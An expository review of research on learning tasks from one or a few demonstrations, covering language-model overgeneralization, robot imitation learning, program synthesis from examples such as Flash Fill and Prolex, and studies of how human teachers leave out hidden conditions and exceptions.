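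Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, separated the two by editing the training text of language models. They trained small models on 26 million words of transcribed conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs ("laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze", "smile" and "go"), they made one version of the text without sentences such as "she made him laugh", and another without the same number of other sentences containing the verb. "Laugh" occurs as a verb 1,781 times in the full text, 99 of them in the "made him laugh" pattern. After training, they measured how improbable 100 new sentences of the type "Tommy laughed Mary" were under each model.

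If preemption worked verb by verb, removing "made him laugh" should have made "Tommy laughed Mary" more probable, but it generally became less probable. The results leaned towards preemption only when the researchers removed the pattern for every verb, 7,452 cases in total, and even then the effect was weak. During training, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect patterns mostly rose or fell together after a batch of text containing "made him laugh". The researchers' explanation is that the model learns from verbs such as "boil", which allow both patterns, that the two are related, so evidence for one also supports the other.

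The models trained on the full text still preferred "made Mary laugh" to "laughed Mary" for all six verbs, so they had learned to avoid the error in some other way. These results come from small models and many examples, so they do not show what a large model does with one demonstration. They still raise a concern about teaching by contrast. If the bookkeeper recorded a credit note being filed without payment, a person would probably see that as evidence against paying credit notes, but a learner that mainly picks up similarities might link credit notes more closely to the invoice routine.

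### How much text stands behind one prompt

Commercial language models are trained on far more text than the models in that experiment. BabyLM, a research challenge on training models with little text, allows at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is on the order of 100,000 times as much text.

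The comparison leaves out much of what children learn from seeing what people are talking about, handling objects and getting replies, because transcripts record little of this. Wang, Shi and Misra suggest that information about the situation in which someone speaks might help models learn from preemption. Still, the difference in scale affects how to interpret a model's success after one example in a prompt. The example may teach the model something new, or it may only indicate which familiar task the user has in mind. Paying a supplier's invoice is a familiar task, so a correct result is weak evidence that the model could learn an unfamiliar procedure just as quickly.

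Unfamiliar puzzles, such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, are a better test. The solver sees a few worked examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new case. In the original format, each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the solver has to produce the output grid for a new input. A high score shows that a system can find many such rules from a few well-chosen examples. It does not show what the system would do with one example, since a single pair often fits several rules. These grid puzzles also do not test whether a system can tell where a rule stops applying, because the rule always applies to the test grid.

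### Why small errors matter for robots

A robot has another problem, because its own mistakes change what it sees next. Suppose a person guides a robot's hand once to put a key in a lock, and a network learns to copy the movement from the camera images. If the hand drifts a few millimetres, the camera shows a view that was not in the demonstration. The network has no example of how to get back, so its next movement may take the hand further away. Researchers call this change in the inputs covariate shift, which is a kind of distribution shift.

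A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If a task takes 100 steps and the robot has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated path for good, it will stay on the path to the end in only about 37% of attempts (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

The usual remedy is to collect more demonstrations, which add positions and corrections to the data. In *MILES*, Papagiannis and Johns (2024) had the robot collect the corrections itself. After one human demonstration, the robot repeatedly moves its hand off the recorded path, by up to about four centimetres and four degrees, and records its camera images, the forces it measures and its movements as it returns. It does this about ten times for each point on the path and discards any return that misses its target. If it has disturbed the object, it stops collecting. A network then trains on these returns joined to the original demonstration.

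Papagiannis and Johns tested this on seven tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Simply replaying the recorded movements succeeded in 6% of attempts. Finding the object's position first and then replaying the movements succeeded in 71%, and MILES in 87%. The extra data helped most where precision mattered. Success at inserting a USB stick rose from 10% with the position-finding method to 70% with MILES, while success at putting bread in a toaster fell from 100% to 95%.

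The person gave one demonstration, but the network also learned from about half an hour of practice. This practice teaches the robot how to return to the demonstrated path, which reduces errors in how it does the task. It does not teach the robot when that path is the wrong one to follow, so whoever starts the task has to judge that.

### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

The largest test of this kind avoids most of the learning that causes covariate shift. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks with one demonstration each. They recorded all the demonstrations in 17 hours, or about one a minute. Their method, MT3, stores the demonstrations and looks one up when it needs it, as follows:

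1. A written description of the task, such as "open bottle", selects all stored demonstrations of that skill.
2. From these, MT3 retrieves the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object in front of the robot.
3. It estimates how the object's position differs from the demonstration, and moves the hand to the matching starting point.
4. It replays the recorded hand movement from there, without checking the camera again.

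The third step is alignment and the fourth is interaction. Splitting a task this way saves data because the route to the starting point doesn't matter. A robot can bring a plug to a socket from many directions, so it uses geometry to plan the approach and needs the recording only for the final push, which has to be exact.

The robot tried each task twice, with the object in a new position and 5 to 20 other objects around it. It succeeded in 78.25% of trials with the objects it had seen in demonstrations. On 100 further tasks with new objects, it succeeded in 68%. Tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping, stirring and grasping, mostly had success rates above 80%, while inserting a plug or hanging up a small key often failed.

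MT3 relied on more than the single demonstration it received for each task. It uses networks already trained on other data to find the named object in the image, compare shapes and estimate positions. The 1,000 tasks also used only 534 distinct skills, so each skill had nearly two demonstrations on average, though on different objects. The designers supplied a further prior by dividing tasks into alignment and interaction.

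In smaller experiments, Dreczkowski and colleagues compared MT3 with methods that train a network for some or all of the movement. With three demonstrations per task, MT3 outperformed every alternative, even when the alternatives had 50. But built-in assumptions that help a learner with one example can hold it back when it has many. Between 10 and 50 demonstrations, a single network trained on whole movements improved faster than methods that split the movement into parts, and the researchers expect it to overtake them with enough data.

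The failures show that MT3 handles a new object as if it were identical to the one in the retrieved demonstration. This works for most mugs, because their handles are in roughly the same place. It fails for a kettle if the position estimate does not account for the spout, which can leave the robot's hand turned by 180 degrees. MT3 also failed to line up with the card slot on a cash register, because the slot's position varied between registers while their overall shape did not. Sometimes the important difference was an invisible one, such as stiffness. Pushing a book into a backpack can require lifting the flap with the book, and a stiff flap responds differently from a soft one.

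An expert examined the failures on familiar objects and attributed 23.9% to errors in estimating position, 22.3% to retrieving an unsuitable demonstration, 20.2% to problems with an object already in the robot's hand, such as a different grip, and 19.5% to errors in identifying the target object in the image. Retrieving an unsuitable demonstration therefore caused about 5% of all trials with familiar objects to fail, even though the robot had already used the written description to select the skill.

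Covering more tasks can also make retrieval harder. When researchers spread 150 demonstrations over 50 tasks instead of 10, MT3 got better at handling new objects, because it was more likely to have a demonstration on a similar object, but worse at handling objects it had already seen. It sometimes chose a demonstration on a different object because that object's position was a closer match. Each task also had only 3 demonstrations instead of 15, which could explain part of the decline.

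MT3's success rates measure how well the robot carries out a task after a person has named it. They do not cover the bookkeeper's problem, because the robot never had to decide whether to act.

### Knowledge learned before the demonstration

Earlier robots used background knowledge to adapt a demonstration by changing the plan instead of the hand movement. *Towards Robust One-shot Task Execution using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Daruna, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has seen someone clean a kitchen counter with a napkin from the cabinet. In another home, the napkins may be elsewhere or there may be none. When a step fails, the paper's system looks first for other likely places for the object, then for another object that can do the same job, and finally for another action with the same effect.

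The system gets these suggestions from a graph of about 4,500 facts about rooms, objects and actions, taken from a household simulator. After training on the graph, it can also guess facts missing from the graph, such as that a feather duster might be on a shelf. A physical robot successfully adapted five demonstrated plans in 38 of 50 changed environments, and 10 of those successes depended on such guesses. The researchers attribute all 12 failures to problems such as object detection or a poor grip, not to unsuitable substitutions.

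In simulation, the researchers also tested a method that lacked this background knowledge and collected solved examples as it went along. It needed about 243 more demonstrations on average to approach the performance of the system that had seen one, which gives a rough idea of how much the background knowledge helped. But every test environment contained a valid solution, and the researchers had excluded unreasonable ones, so the system had no chance to over-generalise by cleaning when it should have stopped.

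Later systems also use stored experience. *Robot see, robot do* (DiPietro, 2025) describes RHyME, a Cornell University system that learns a task from a single video of a person doing it. To follow a video of someone moving a mug to a sink, the robot searches a bank of earlier videos for similar actions, such as grasping a cup. RHyME also needs about 30 minutes of robot data, because people and robots move differently.

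### When earlier learning does not fit

A learner that does well from a few examples can fail abruptly when a new rule falls just outside its earlier training. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) showed this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, using a network that Lake and Baroni published in 2023. Lake and Baroni trained it on many small artificial languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". For each new language, the network gets several worked examples in its input. One colour word appears in only one of them, by itself, and the network must then combine it correctly with the operations.

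During training, each operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network failed when Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "repeat three times" to "repeat nine times". It also failed on "repeat once", which only requires copying the disc already in the input. In another test, they trained a new version on rules shorter and longer than four, but none of length four. It could not reliably learn a length-four rule from examples.

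Details that should have been irrelevant also affected the results. On one type of phrase, the network was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. It had several examples of each language, so these failures can occur even when a learner has more than one example. The network is also small and was trained for a single kind of puzzle, and broader training should reduce such failures. But its success on familiar rules did not show where it would fail.

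The same problem could arise in the bookkeeper's office. A model trained on a lot of accounting text may handle credit notes correctly, but that text cannot have shown that this firm's parent company pays one supplier's invoices. If the recording does not show this either, the model will apply the general pattern it learned for invoices and pay them a second time.

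## Systems that write a program from examples

A model that pays those invoices a second time does not show the rule it is following. Some systems instead write the rule as a program, so a person can check its scope before anything goes wrong. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for abstract reasoning, gives a small example. A system sees the list [5,6] become [10,12]. The rule could be "double each element" or "double the first element, then the second". Both rules turn [7,8] into [14,16], so testing another pair would not distinguish them, but anyone who reads the second rule can see that it does not cover a list of three.

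### Near misses and proofs

Two early methods made up for the lack of examples, one with a carefully chosen counterexample and the other with background knowledge. In 1970 Patrick Winston, a researcher at MIT, taught a program what an arch is using descriptions of toy blocks. He first described an arch, in which two upright blocks held up a third, and then the same blocks with the uprights touching, which he labelled as not an arch. Winston called such a counterexample a near miss. Because only one thing had changed, the program could conclude that the uprights of an arch must not touch. Two changes would have left it unclear which one mattered. The credit note marked "do not pay", one of the four examples that would teach the bookkeeper's rule, is also a near miss.

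The other method needs no counterexample, but the learner must already have a theory of the subject. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a learner that proves its one example is correct, then keeps only the features the proof uses.

In their main example, the learner sees a red box on a blue end table. It also gets the owners of both objects and the box's volume (1) and density (0.1). It already has a definition, which makes x safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. But the example does not list which objects are fragile or lighter, so the learner has to restate the definition in terms of features it can look up, such as volume or type of furniture. It does this in five steps:

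1. It multiplies the box's volume by its density, which gives a weight of 0.1.
2. The example gives no weight for the end table, so the learner uses a background rule that end tables weigh 5 by default.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table, and the definition makes the stack safe. This completes the proof.
4. It discards everything that the proof did not use, including the colours and the owners.
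5. It works back through the proof and replaces particular values with conditions under which each step still holds. The box becomes any object x, and the weight of 0.1 becomes any weight below 5.

The resulting rule is that x is safe to stack on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5. From one example, the learner infers that the weight can vary within a limit and that colour is irrelevant. The rule is still narrower than the definition because the proof covered only one way for a stack to be safe, so it does not apply to, for example, a box on a sturdy desk.

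However, any mistake in the background theory carries over into the learned rule. Suppose a fragile end table weighs 2 and a box weighs 4. The definition forbids this stack, but the learned rule allows it, because the rule checks only that y is an end table, not how much it weighs. The rule also comes with a proof, which makes it look certain. More examples of boxes on end tables would not expose the mistake if the learner proved each one correct in the same way.

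Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a sufficient theory for most real tasks. Without one, a system has to guess at the missing parts. They describe ANALOGY, a program for learning what a cup is that Winston and others published in 1983. It had no general theory of stability, but its stored description of a brick linked the brick's flat bottom to its stability. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the program applied this link to the cup and then implicitly assumed it held for every object. By that rule, even a tall, narrow vase would be stable if it had a flat bottom.

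The same thing could happen with the March recording. The agent could prove that the March payment was correct from either of two theories. If its theory is that a firm owes whatever a supplier's document lists as due, it will learn to pay credit notes as well as invoices. If its theory is that only invoices create debts, it will learn to pay only invoices.

### How Flash Fill stores millions of programs

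Many later systems find all the programs in a small, specialised language that reproduce the example, and then choose one, without trying to explain the example. Flash Fill, which Microsoft introduced in Excel 2013, works this way. The user types the desired result next to one or two cells, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe a user who had a column of first names and typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger".

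Flash Fill's programs join pieces of text. Each piece is either fixed text or a part of the input, which the program locates by its start and end. The "r" in "Mr." could be fixed text or the first letter of "Roger" in lower case. Singh and Gulwani report that Flash Fill finds over 1,000 ways to get that "r" from the input and over 10,000 ways to get "Roger". Combining these gives more than 10 million programs, all consistent with the one example.

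Listing every program that fits the examples would take too long, so Flash Fill uses version-space algebra, a way of storing and combining large sets of programs through the parts they share. Suppose there are 100 ways to describe where a piece of text starts and 100 ways to describe where it ends. Any start can be paired with any end, so the system can store two lists of 100 instead of 10,000 pairs.

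It also shares pieces between programs by arranging them in a network. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so there are ten points before, between and after them. An arrow runs from each point to every later one and carries all the expressions that produce the text in between. Each route from the first point to the last is a way to build the whole result. The network needs only 45 arrows to cover the 256 ways to cut nine characters into pieces. When the user gives a second example, the system can find the programs that fit both by intersecting the two sets of programs, again without listing their members.

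The table shows what two of the 10 million programs do with the rest of the user's column.

| Input | "M", then a fixed "r", then ". " and the name | "M", then the name's first letter in lower case, then ". " and the name |
|---|---|---|
| Roger | Mr. Roger | Mr. Roger |
| Simon | Mr. Simon | Ms. Simon |
| Benjamin | Mr. Benjamin | Mb. Benjamin |
| John | Mr. John | Mj. John |

"Mb. Benjamin" is obviously wrong, but "Ms. Simon" is easier to miss because "Ms." is a real title.

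### How it chooses one

A rule that treats single letters as fixed text would solve this case but cause errors elsewhere. Another user typed "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser", where the "M" has to come from the name. If the program treats it as fixed text, "Louis Johnson" becomes "M.Johnson" instead of "L.Johnson".

Singh and Gulwani therefore had the system learn how to rank programs from other tasks. Each training task came with five examples. The researchers counted a program as correct if it reproduced all five, and as incorrect if it reproduced one but not all. The system scores each program with a weighted sum of features, such as how long a piece of text is, whether the text on either side of it is fixed, and how often a particular expression occurs in practice. Training adjusts the weights so that at least one correct program outranks every incorrect one. The other correct programs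 can rank anywhere, because Excel needs only one correct program.

They tested this on 175 tasks from Excel's product team and help forums, using some for training and the rest for testing. The earlier, hand-written ranking preferred the smallest and simplest program. The learned ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In one run with 123 test tasks, one example was enough for 91 of them (74%) with the learned ranking and for none with the earlier one. The true improvement may be larger, because the earlier ranking used all five available examples on 72 tasks and might have needed more.

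Of the other 32 tasks (26%), 19 needed a second example, nine needed three or four, and four used all five. Another of Singh and Gulwani's cases suggests one reason a task might need more than one example. A user wants to extract the city from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". One program takes the third word made of letters, and another takes the text between the first two commas. Both return "Cambridge", but for a Los Angeles address the first returns "Los". The Cambridge address doesn't show that a city's name can have two words. Even the 74% of tasks that needed only one example might include programs that fail on rarer kinds of rows, because the test checked each program against only five examples.

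When Flash Fill picks the wrong program, Excel fills the column with ordinary text and shows neither an error message nor the program. A user who notices "Los" can correct that cell, which gives Flash Fill a second example. This works well for a short list, but errors are easy to miss in a long one. If a program mishandles 1% of the rows, someone who checks 20 random rows has about an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. Some other interfaces let the user choose between candidate programs.

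### Household programs from one demonstration

Flash Fill's examples contain only an input and an output, while a demonstration also shows the steps in between. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) presents Prolex, a tool that uses these steps to write robot programs with loops and conditions. In the paper's main example, each of two rooms has two sheets on a bed. In the demonstration, one sheet from the first room and both from the second go into laundry bins. The remaining sheet is clean, and the intended program collects only dirty sheets.

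Prolex first replaces each object with its type, so grabbing the first sheet and grabbing the third become the same action. It then looks for short patterns in the sequence of actions, turning a repeated stretch into a loop and a stretch that is sometimes absent into a condition. The result is an outline with gaps for details such as which sheets to take.

To fill the gaps, Prolex uses a small language model to estimate which words are likely. For the type of sheet, the model gives "dirty" a probability of 75%, "folded" 20% and "white" 2%. Prolex tries the likely options first and keeps a program only if it reproduces the demonstration. These probabilities could mislead a robot in a home where someone sorts the washing by colour.

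The clean sheet also helps, because Prolex receives a description of everything in the rooms, including what the demonstration left alone. A program that collected every sheet would grab four, but the demonstration grabs only three, so Prolex rejects that program. The clean sheet therefore works as a negative example that nobody had to label. The March recording had no negative example, because it included no document that the bookkeeper looked at and chose not to pay.

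Patton and colleagues tested Prolex on 40 household tasks in each of three simulated homes, for a total of 120 tests. Within 120 seconds, it found a program consistent with the demonstration in 80% of them. In 81% of those cases, the program matched the intended one after a single demonstration. Prolex therefore found the intended program in about 65% of all tests, found a wrong program that still reproduced the demonstration in about 15%, and found no program in 20%.

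Patton and colleagues traced the wrong programs to the contents of the demonstration. If every sheet in the home is dirty, Prolex cannot learn that only dirty sheets should be collected, and its program will collect clean ones in other homes. If there is only one sheet, Prolex may leave out the loop, and the program will handle only one sheet in a home that has several. The three homes had between 140 and 1,109 objects. Prolex chose the intended program more often in homes with more objects, where fewer programs act on exactly the same objects as the demonstration.

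These conditions favoured Prolex. The researchers produced the demonstrations by running the intended program, which avoided the slips and shortcuts of a human teacher. Prolex also had a complete list of the objects and their properties, whereas a real robot would have to work these out from its cameras.

### Language models as programmers

Language models can write programs in a general language such as Python, which can express far more rules than Flash Fill's language. They can also use facts that the examples do not contain. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write programs that reorganise tables. An older search-based tool failed on a task that involved languages and their standard codes, such as "ar" for Arabic, but GPT-4o solved it.

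But GPT-4o also generalised wrongly. In one example table, the rows were numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its program used these numbers as positions in a list. The program crashed on the next table, where the numbers were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Another program was meant to extract the year an author died. It turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065, although the example had turned "6-Nov-62" into 1962. Either the program did not reproduce its own example, or it treated 62 and 65 differently for no good reason. Zhang and Park note that people would assume an author's death is in the past.

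In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested how often a program that fits its examples is also the intended one. They gave models ten inputs and outputs of a hidden Python function, then searched for further inputs on which the model's program and the hidden function gave different results. The first program from OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 18 models tested, fitted all ten examples on 67.6% of problems but passed the further tests on only 38.9%, so more than two in five of the programs that fitted all ten examples were wrong.

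This standard is strict, and some of the failures might not matter to a user. In one case, a model wrote a function to check whether all the items in a list were different. It failed because the hidden function stopped with an error on certain unusual items and the model's version did not, though many users would prefer the version without the error.

A few words about the task can supply some of the information the examples lack. In the full version of the benchmark, models could request more examples and had two chances to submit a program for testing. When Wei and colleagues also showed them the function's real name, such as "is_palindrome", o3-mini's success rate rose from 52.7% to 59.5%, and GPT-4o's from 28.7% to 37.8%.

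Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, used the same functions, without their names, to test what models infer from one example. They had six small open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each write 64 candidate programs per task. They dropped the candidates that did not fit the example, then grouped those that gave identical outputs on a set of test inputs. The group with the most weight matched the intended function in only 14% to 22% of tasks. For every model, this group was right far less often than its share of the weight suggested, so the models were overconfident.

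Chan and Cotterell then let the system ask for the correct output on inputs where the groups disagreed, until one group held more than half of the weight. The share of tasks solved rose to between 17% and 33%, but 34% to 63% of runs still settled on a wrong program. They proved that an exact version of the method returns a wrong group only when that group started with more weight than the right one and fits every answer received. Questions therefore correct a wrong favourite only if an answer contradicts it. Many other runs failed because the model could not produce a candidate that fitted the answers.

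The table compares how often each system ended up with the intended program, as a share of all tasks.

| System | Examples | Tasks | Intended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Fill with learned ranking | 1 | 123 spreadsheet tasks | 74% |
| Prolex | 1 | 120 household tests | about 65% |
| o3-mini, first program | 10 | 2,228 Python problems | 38.9% |
| Six small open models, no questions | 1 | 1,114 Python functions | 14–22% |

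The tasks are too different for these results to show whether language models choose the intended program more or less often than the older systems. The Python functions include competition problems, while Flash Fill and Prolex each choose programs from a language designed for one kind of work. Chan and Cotterell also note that the hidden functions may not be the ones that people would find most plausible. A version of GPT-3.5 solved none of Prolex's own tasks when it received the full description of the home, but that model is several years old. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on all of these tasks, though neither Python experiment included them.

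*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested frontier models, but asked them to predict outputs rather than write programs. Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a tiny artificial computer, which let them calculate exactly how probable each output was after each example, under a prior that favours short programs. The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But as more examples arrived, they lost the correct answer to one task they had already solved for every two they gained. The exact calculation lost one for every nine it gained, and always recovered it. The models were not told which prior to use, so some of the gap may arise because they favoured different programs.

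Examples can even stop a model from using a rule it could otherwise apply. *FindStatBench* (2026) tested eleven models on writing programs for problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. On some famous constructions, a written description alone was enough for a perfect score, but adding five worked examples could reduce the score to nearly zero. *FindStatBench* attributes this to the examples drawing the models away from the standard solution. If the same happens in office work, an agent that can already handle supplier invoices might do better with a plain request than with a request and a recording.

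## What people leave out when they demonstrate a task

A recording should give an agent the information that a plain request leaves out, but much of it never gets recorded because the right behaviour depends on facts that only the teacher knows. McDaniel, in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, calls these facts hidden state. For the bookkeeper, they might include which suppliers the parent company pays. McDaniel adds that users often don't realise they are relying on such facts, or assume the facts are obvious.

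### Two ways to watch a user, and how hints help

McDaniel distinguishes two kinds of interface by who decides when teaching happens. A passive watcher runs in the background and offers help when it recognises a pattern, as Microsoft Word does when it corrects spelling or indents a list. It can't normally prompt the user about hidden state, because the user is writing a document, which has no place for a rule that the user could inspect or change. Passive watchers therefore infer as little as possible, and McDaniel thinks they can learn only behaviours that depend on at most one hidden fact. Their failures do little harm, because the user carries on by hand.

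With explicit examples, the user decides when to teach, shows the system what should happen and expects a working program. Current recording products work this way, since the user starts the recorder. This method can support much more complex programs than passive watching can, but only if the user has some way to express hidden state. McDaniel notes that many systems provide no way to do this, and these learn nothing more complex than a system that watches passively.

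His own system, Gamut, lets people build video games by demonstration and add hints about what matters. In one game, the spaceship's picture does not show its speed or direction. The user draws an arrow to represent them, moves the ship to the arrow's tip, and highlights the arrow's old position to mark it as important. Another system, Cima, also let users mark what the program should ignore. The bookkeeper could use both kinds of hint, highlighting the word "invoice" before paying and marking "March" as irrelevant.

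Hints work only if the teacher knows what to mark. A bookkeeper who has never thought about negative invoices, for example, won't know to highlight the minus sign. McDaniel considers the user the real programmer in these systems, because the computer only records the user's thinking in a more convenient way.

### Experts who explain as they work

Talking through a demonstration could reveal some of the hidden state, but experts leave out a lot even when they try to explain everything. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors, having asked them to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons in detail and used the answers to list the essential steps and decisions, such as judging how hard to push the instrument without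 causing harm.

While teaching, the three surgeons mentioned only 25%, 38% and 43% of the decisions, although their department regarded them all as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to long practice, which makes a skill so automatic that experts lose conscious access to parts of it.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. They left out 73% of the decisions and 51% of the actions. In later interviews, experts left out 56% of all steps without prompting and 34% with skilled questioning.

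Both studies are very small, and the learners were doctors, who need less explanation than software does. Some decisions may also have gone unmentioned because the patient gave no reason to raise them. Sullivan and colleagues accept that a harder case might have brought out more.

### Do people mention exceptions without being asked?

People also leave out conditions when they only have to describe a task. In *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) showed 58 people recruited online a task each, mostly in pictures, in which a phone assistant had to act differently in different conditions. They then asked each person how they would explain the task to the assistant. The example answers that participants saw first all stated what to do otherwise, but 18% of the 39 descriptions the researchers analysed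 left out an "otherwise" that the task needed. For example, "Play upbeat music until 8pm every day" leaves out what to play after eight. Another 33% left out an "otherwise" that a person could be expected to infer.

In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), 20 competitive soccer players taught tactics to a system built on a small OpenAI model. Each player wore a mixed-reality headset and recorded two demonstrations of one tactic, explaining it while acting it out among virtual players. The model then wrote a program from the video, speech and recorded actions.

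The players gave the first programs an average score of about 70% for correct behaviour, although 19 of the 20 said teaching had been easy. The researchers also measured completeness, meaning how much of a player's own diagram of the decisions appeared in the program. Ten players' programs scored above 80% on at least one measure. Nine of these ten players had explained the purpose of their actions, and seven had described what to do if things went differently, such as passing when the shot was blocked. Among the other ten, three gave no reasons and four did not consider alternative outcomes.

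Some people add conditions unprompted, but three out of ten of the more successful teachers did not. Ordinary users might do worse, because these players had read the scoring criteria before they started so that their teaching would cover those criteria. The link between good explanations and good programs is only a correlation in a small group.

One player demonstrated how to lure a defender away by moving to the side of the field while staying near the teammate who had the ball. The player's explanation mentioned moving to the side but not staying close, so the resulting program allowed any position on that side, including one near the goal and far from the teammate. The program over-generalised because the model relied on the explanation and missed the condition visible in the demonstration. Kim and colleagues note that their system could not detect incomplete instructions.

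### Dividing a task into reusable parts

Teachers can also make a demonstration hard to reuse by recording too much of the task in one piece. In *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022) studied this with 28 people who taught a robot arm to mix soil from pots of sand, manure and lime. Participants moved the arm by hand, saved each movement as a named sub-task, and combined the sub-tasks into recipes. They could record a whole mixture at once or divide it into smaller parts. The researchers tested five participants' sets of demonstrations on ten tasks, seven of which were new.

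| What one recording contains | What the robot can do with it | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mixture | Repeat that mixture | 3 of 10 |
| Scooping and pouring one material | Make new mixtures if the pots stay in place | 7 of 10 |
| Scooping only, or pouring only | Make new mixtures even if the pots move | 10 of 10 |

The last two rows differ because the robot treats different things as the goal. If scooping and pouring are one movement, the robot can pour without having sand in the scoop. When someone moves the pot, the arm copies the old location literally, so it scoops air there and tips an empty scoop over the bowl. If scooping is a separate sub-task, its goal is to have sand in the scoop, so the robot has to go to wherever the sand is.

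Without guidance, 10 of 28 participants (35.71%) divided the task at all, including those whose divisions would fail if a pot moved. After written instructions that used cooking eggs as an example, 24 of the 28 divided it. Only seven divided it well enough to work if the pots moved, although the instructions had explained the robot's limitation.

Gopalan and colleagues then tried other kinds of guidance with 24 new participants. Half watched an expert teach the robot a related task, touching blocks in a certain order, and three of these 12 then divided the soil task well enough. The other 12 got written instructions and saw how the robot they had taught would fail once the bowl and the sand had moved. Seven of them succeeded, but with groups this small, the difference is only weak evidence that seeing a failure helps more. All 24 participants then watched a video of an expert teaching part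 of the soil task itself, and all of them succeeded. This video always came last, so earlier practice may have contributed. The approach is also impractical, because an expert who has to film each new task could teach it to the robot directly.

A follow-up tested whether people can transfer what they learn about teaching. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction*, Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had 28 people teach a robot to pack boxes, set a table, mix soil and dispense medicine, in varying orders. After each task, participants watched an expert's solution. They divided later tasks better and taught them faster, even before seeing the expert teach those tasks. Because everyone watched the videos, the study can't show whether practice alone would have been enough. Participants with earlier experience of teaching people were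 not significantly better at dividing tasks.

The improvement can last. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) had ten novices practise with a headset that displayed a good path, grip and speed, while ten others practised without these guides. Two months later, with no guides for anyone, robots taught by the trained group succeeded more often on new tasks, by 24 percentage points when avoiding an obstacle and by 39 when picking up fruit. Each task took at least 30 demonstrations, and the training partly taught people to make them alike. In the researchers' simulations, successful demonstrations that varied in path, grip or timing lowered the robot's success rate by an average of 70 points. Teaching when a rule applies, however, takes varied examples, as Goldman and Kearns showed. Training people to demonstrate consistently could therefore help them teach a movement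 without helping them teach when to use it.

### Poor teachers or poor interfaces

These results could mean that people teach badly, or that the interfaces give them too little help. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) provides evidence that people can teach well. In one experiment, people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Two equally short routes might lead to the right goal, but one also headed towards a wrong goal for part of the way. People who had to show a partner where the goal was took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to get there.

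In another experiment, some colours of tile were safe and others cost points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those teaching it took detours across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard learning algorithm inferred the values of the tiles more accurately from the teaching demonstrations than from the efficient routes, even though its designers had not built it to account for teaching.

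Unlike the bookkeeper, the participants knew exactly what the learner didn't know, and they had earlier played without that information themselves. The dangerous tiles were also on the screen, so a teacher could walk around them to show that they were off limits. The bookkeeper couldn't show how to avoid a credit note in the same way, because there were none in March.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. People gave more informative demonstrations after the robot told them what it was uncertain about.

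Small changes to an interface can also make people more precise. In the study of phone assistants, 33% of participants used vague conditions such as "if it is daytime". Among those who saw a screenshot of the relevant app with an arrow pointing to the information that mattered, only 9% did. They were more likely to give a condition such as "if the current time is before 7 pm".

Some interfaces have no proper place to record an exception. In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested a system that turns browser demonstrations into workflows for language-model agents. The 12 participants found demonstrating natural, and for the harder tasks they rated the system above writing a prompt. But it stored each workflow as a single example without conditions or loops, so a participant who thought of an exception could at best have added it to the written instructions for one step. The researchers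 describe other kinds of changes, such as reordering steps, correcting departure details and repairing broken connections. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people would state exceptions if the system asked for them.

Giving people a place to state exceptions does not guarantee that they will use it well. Myers and McDaniel report in *Demonstrational Interfaces* that a system called InferenceBear let users mark negative examples, but users found the idea hard to understand. The surgeons' omissions also suggest that the interface is not the only cause, since the surgeons could say anything they liked. The best explanation for all these results is that people teach well when they know what the learner is missing, and most interfaces don't show them this. None of these studies compared a group that had a place to state exceptions with a group that didn't, so how much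 of the problem a better interface would solve is unknown.

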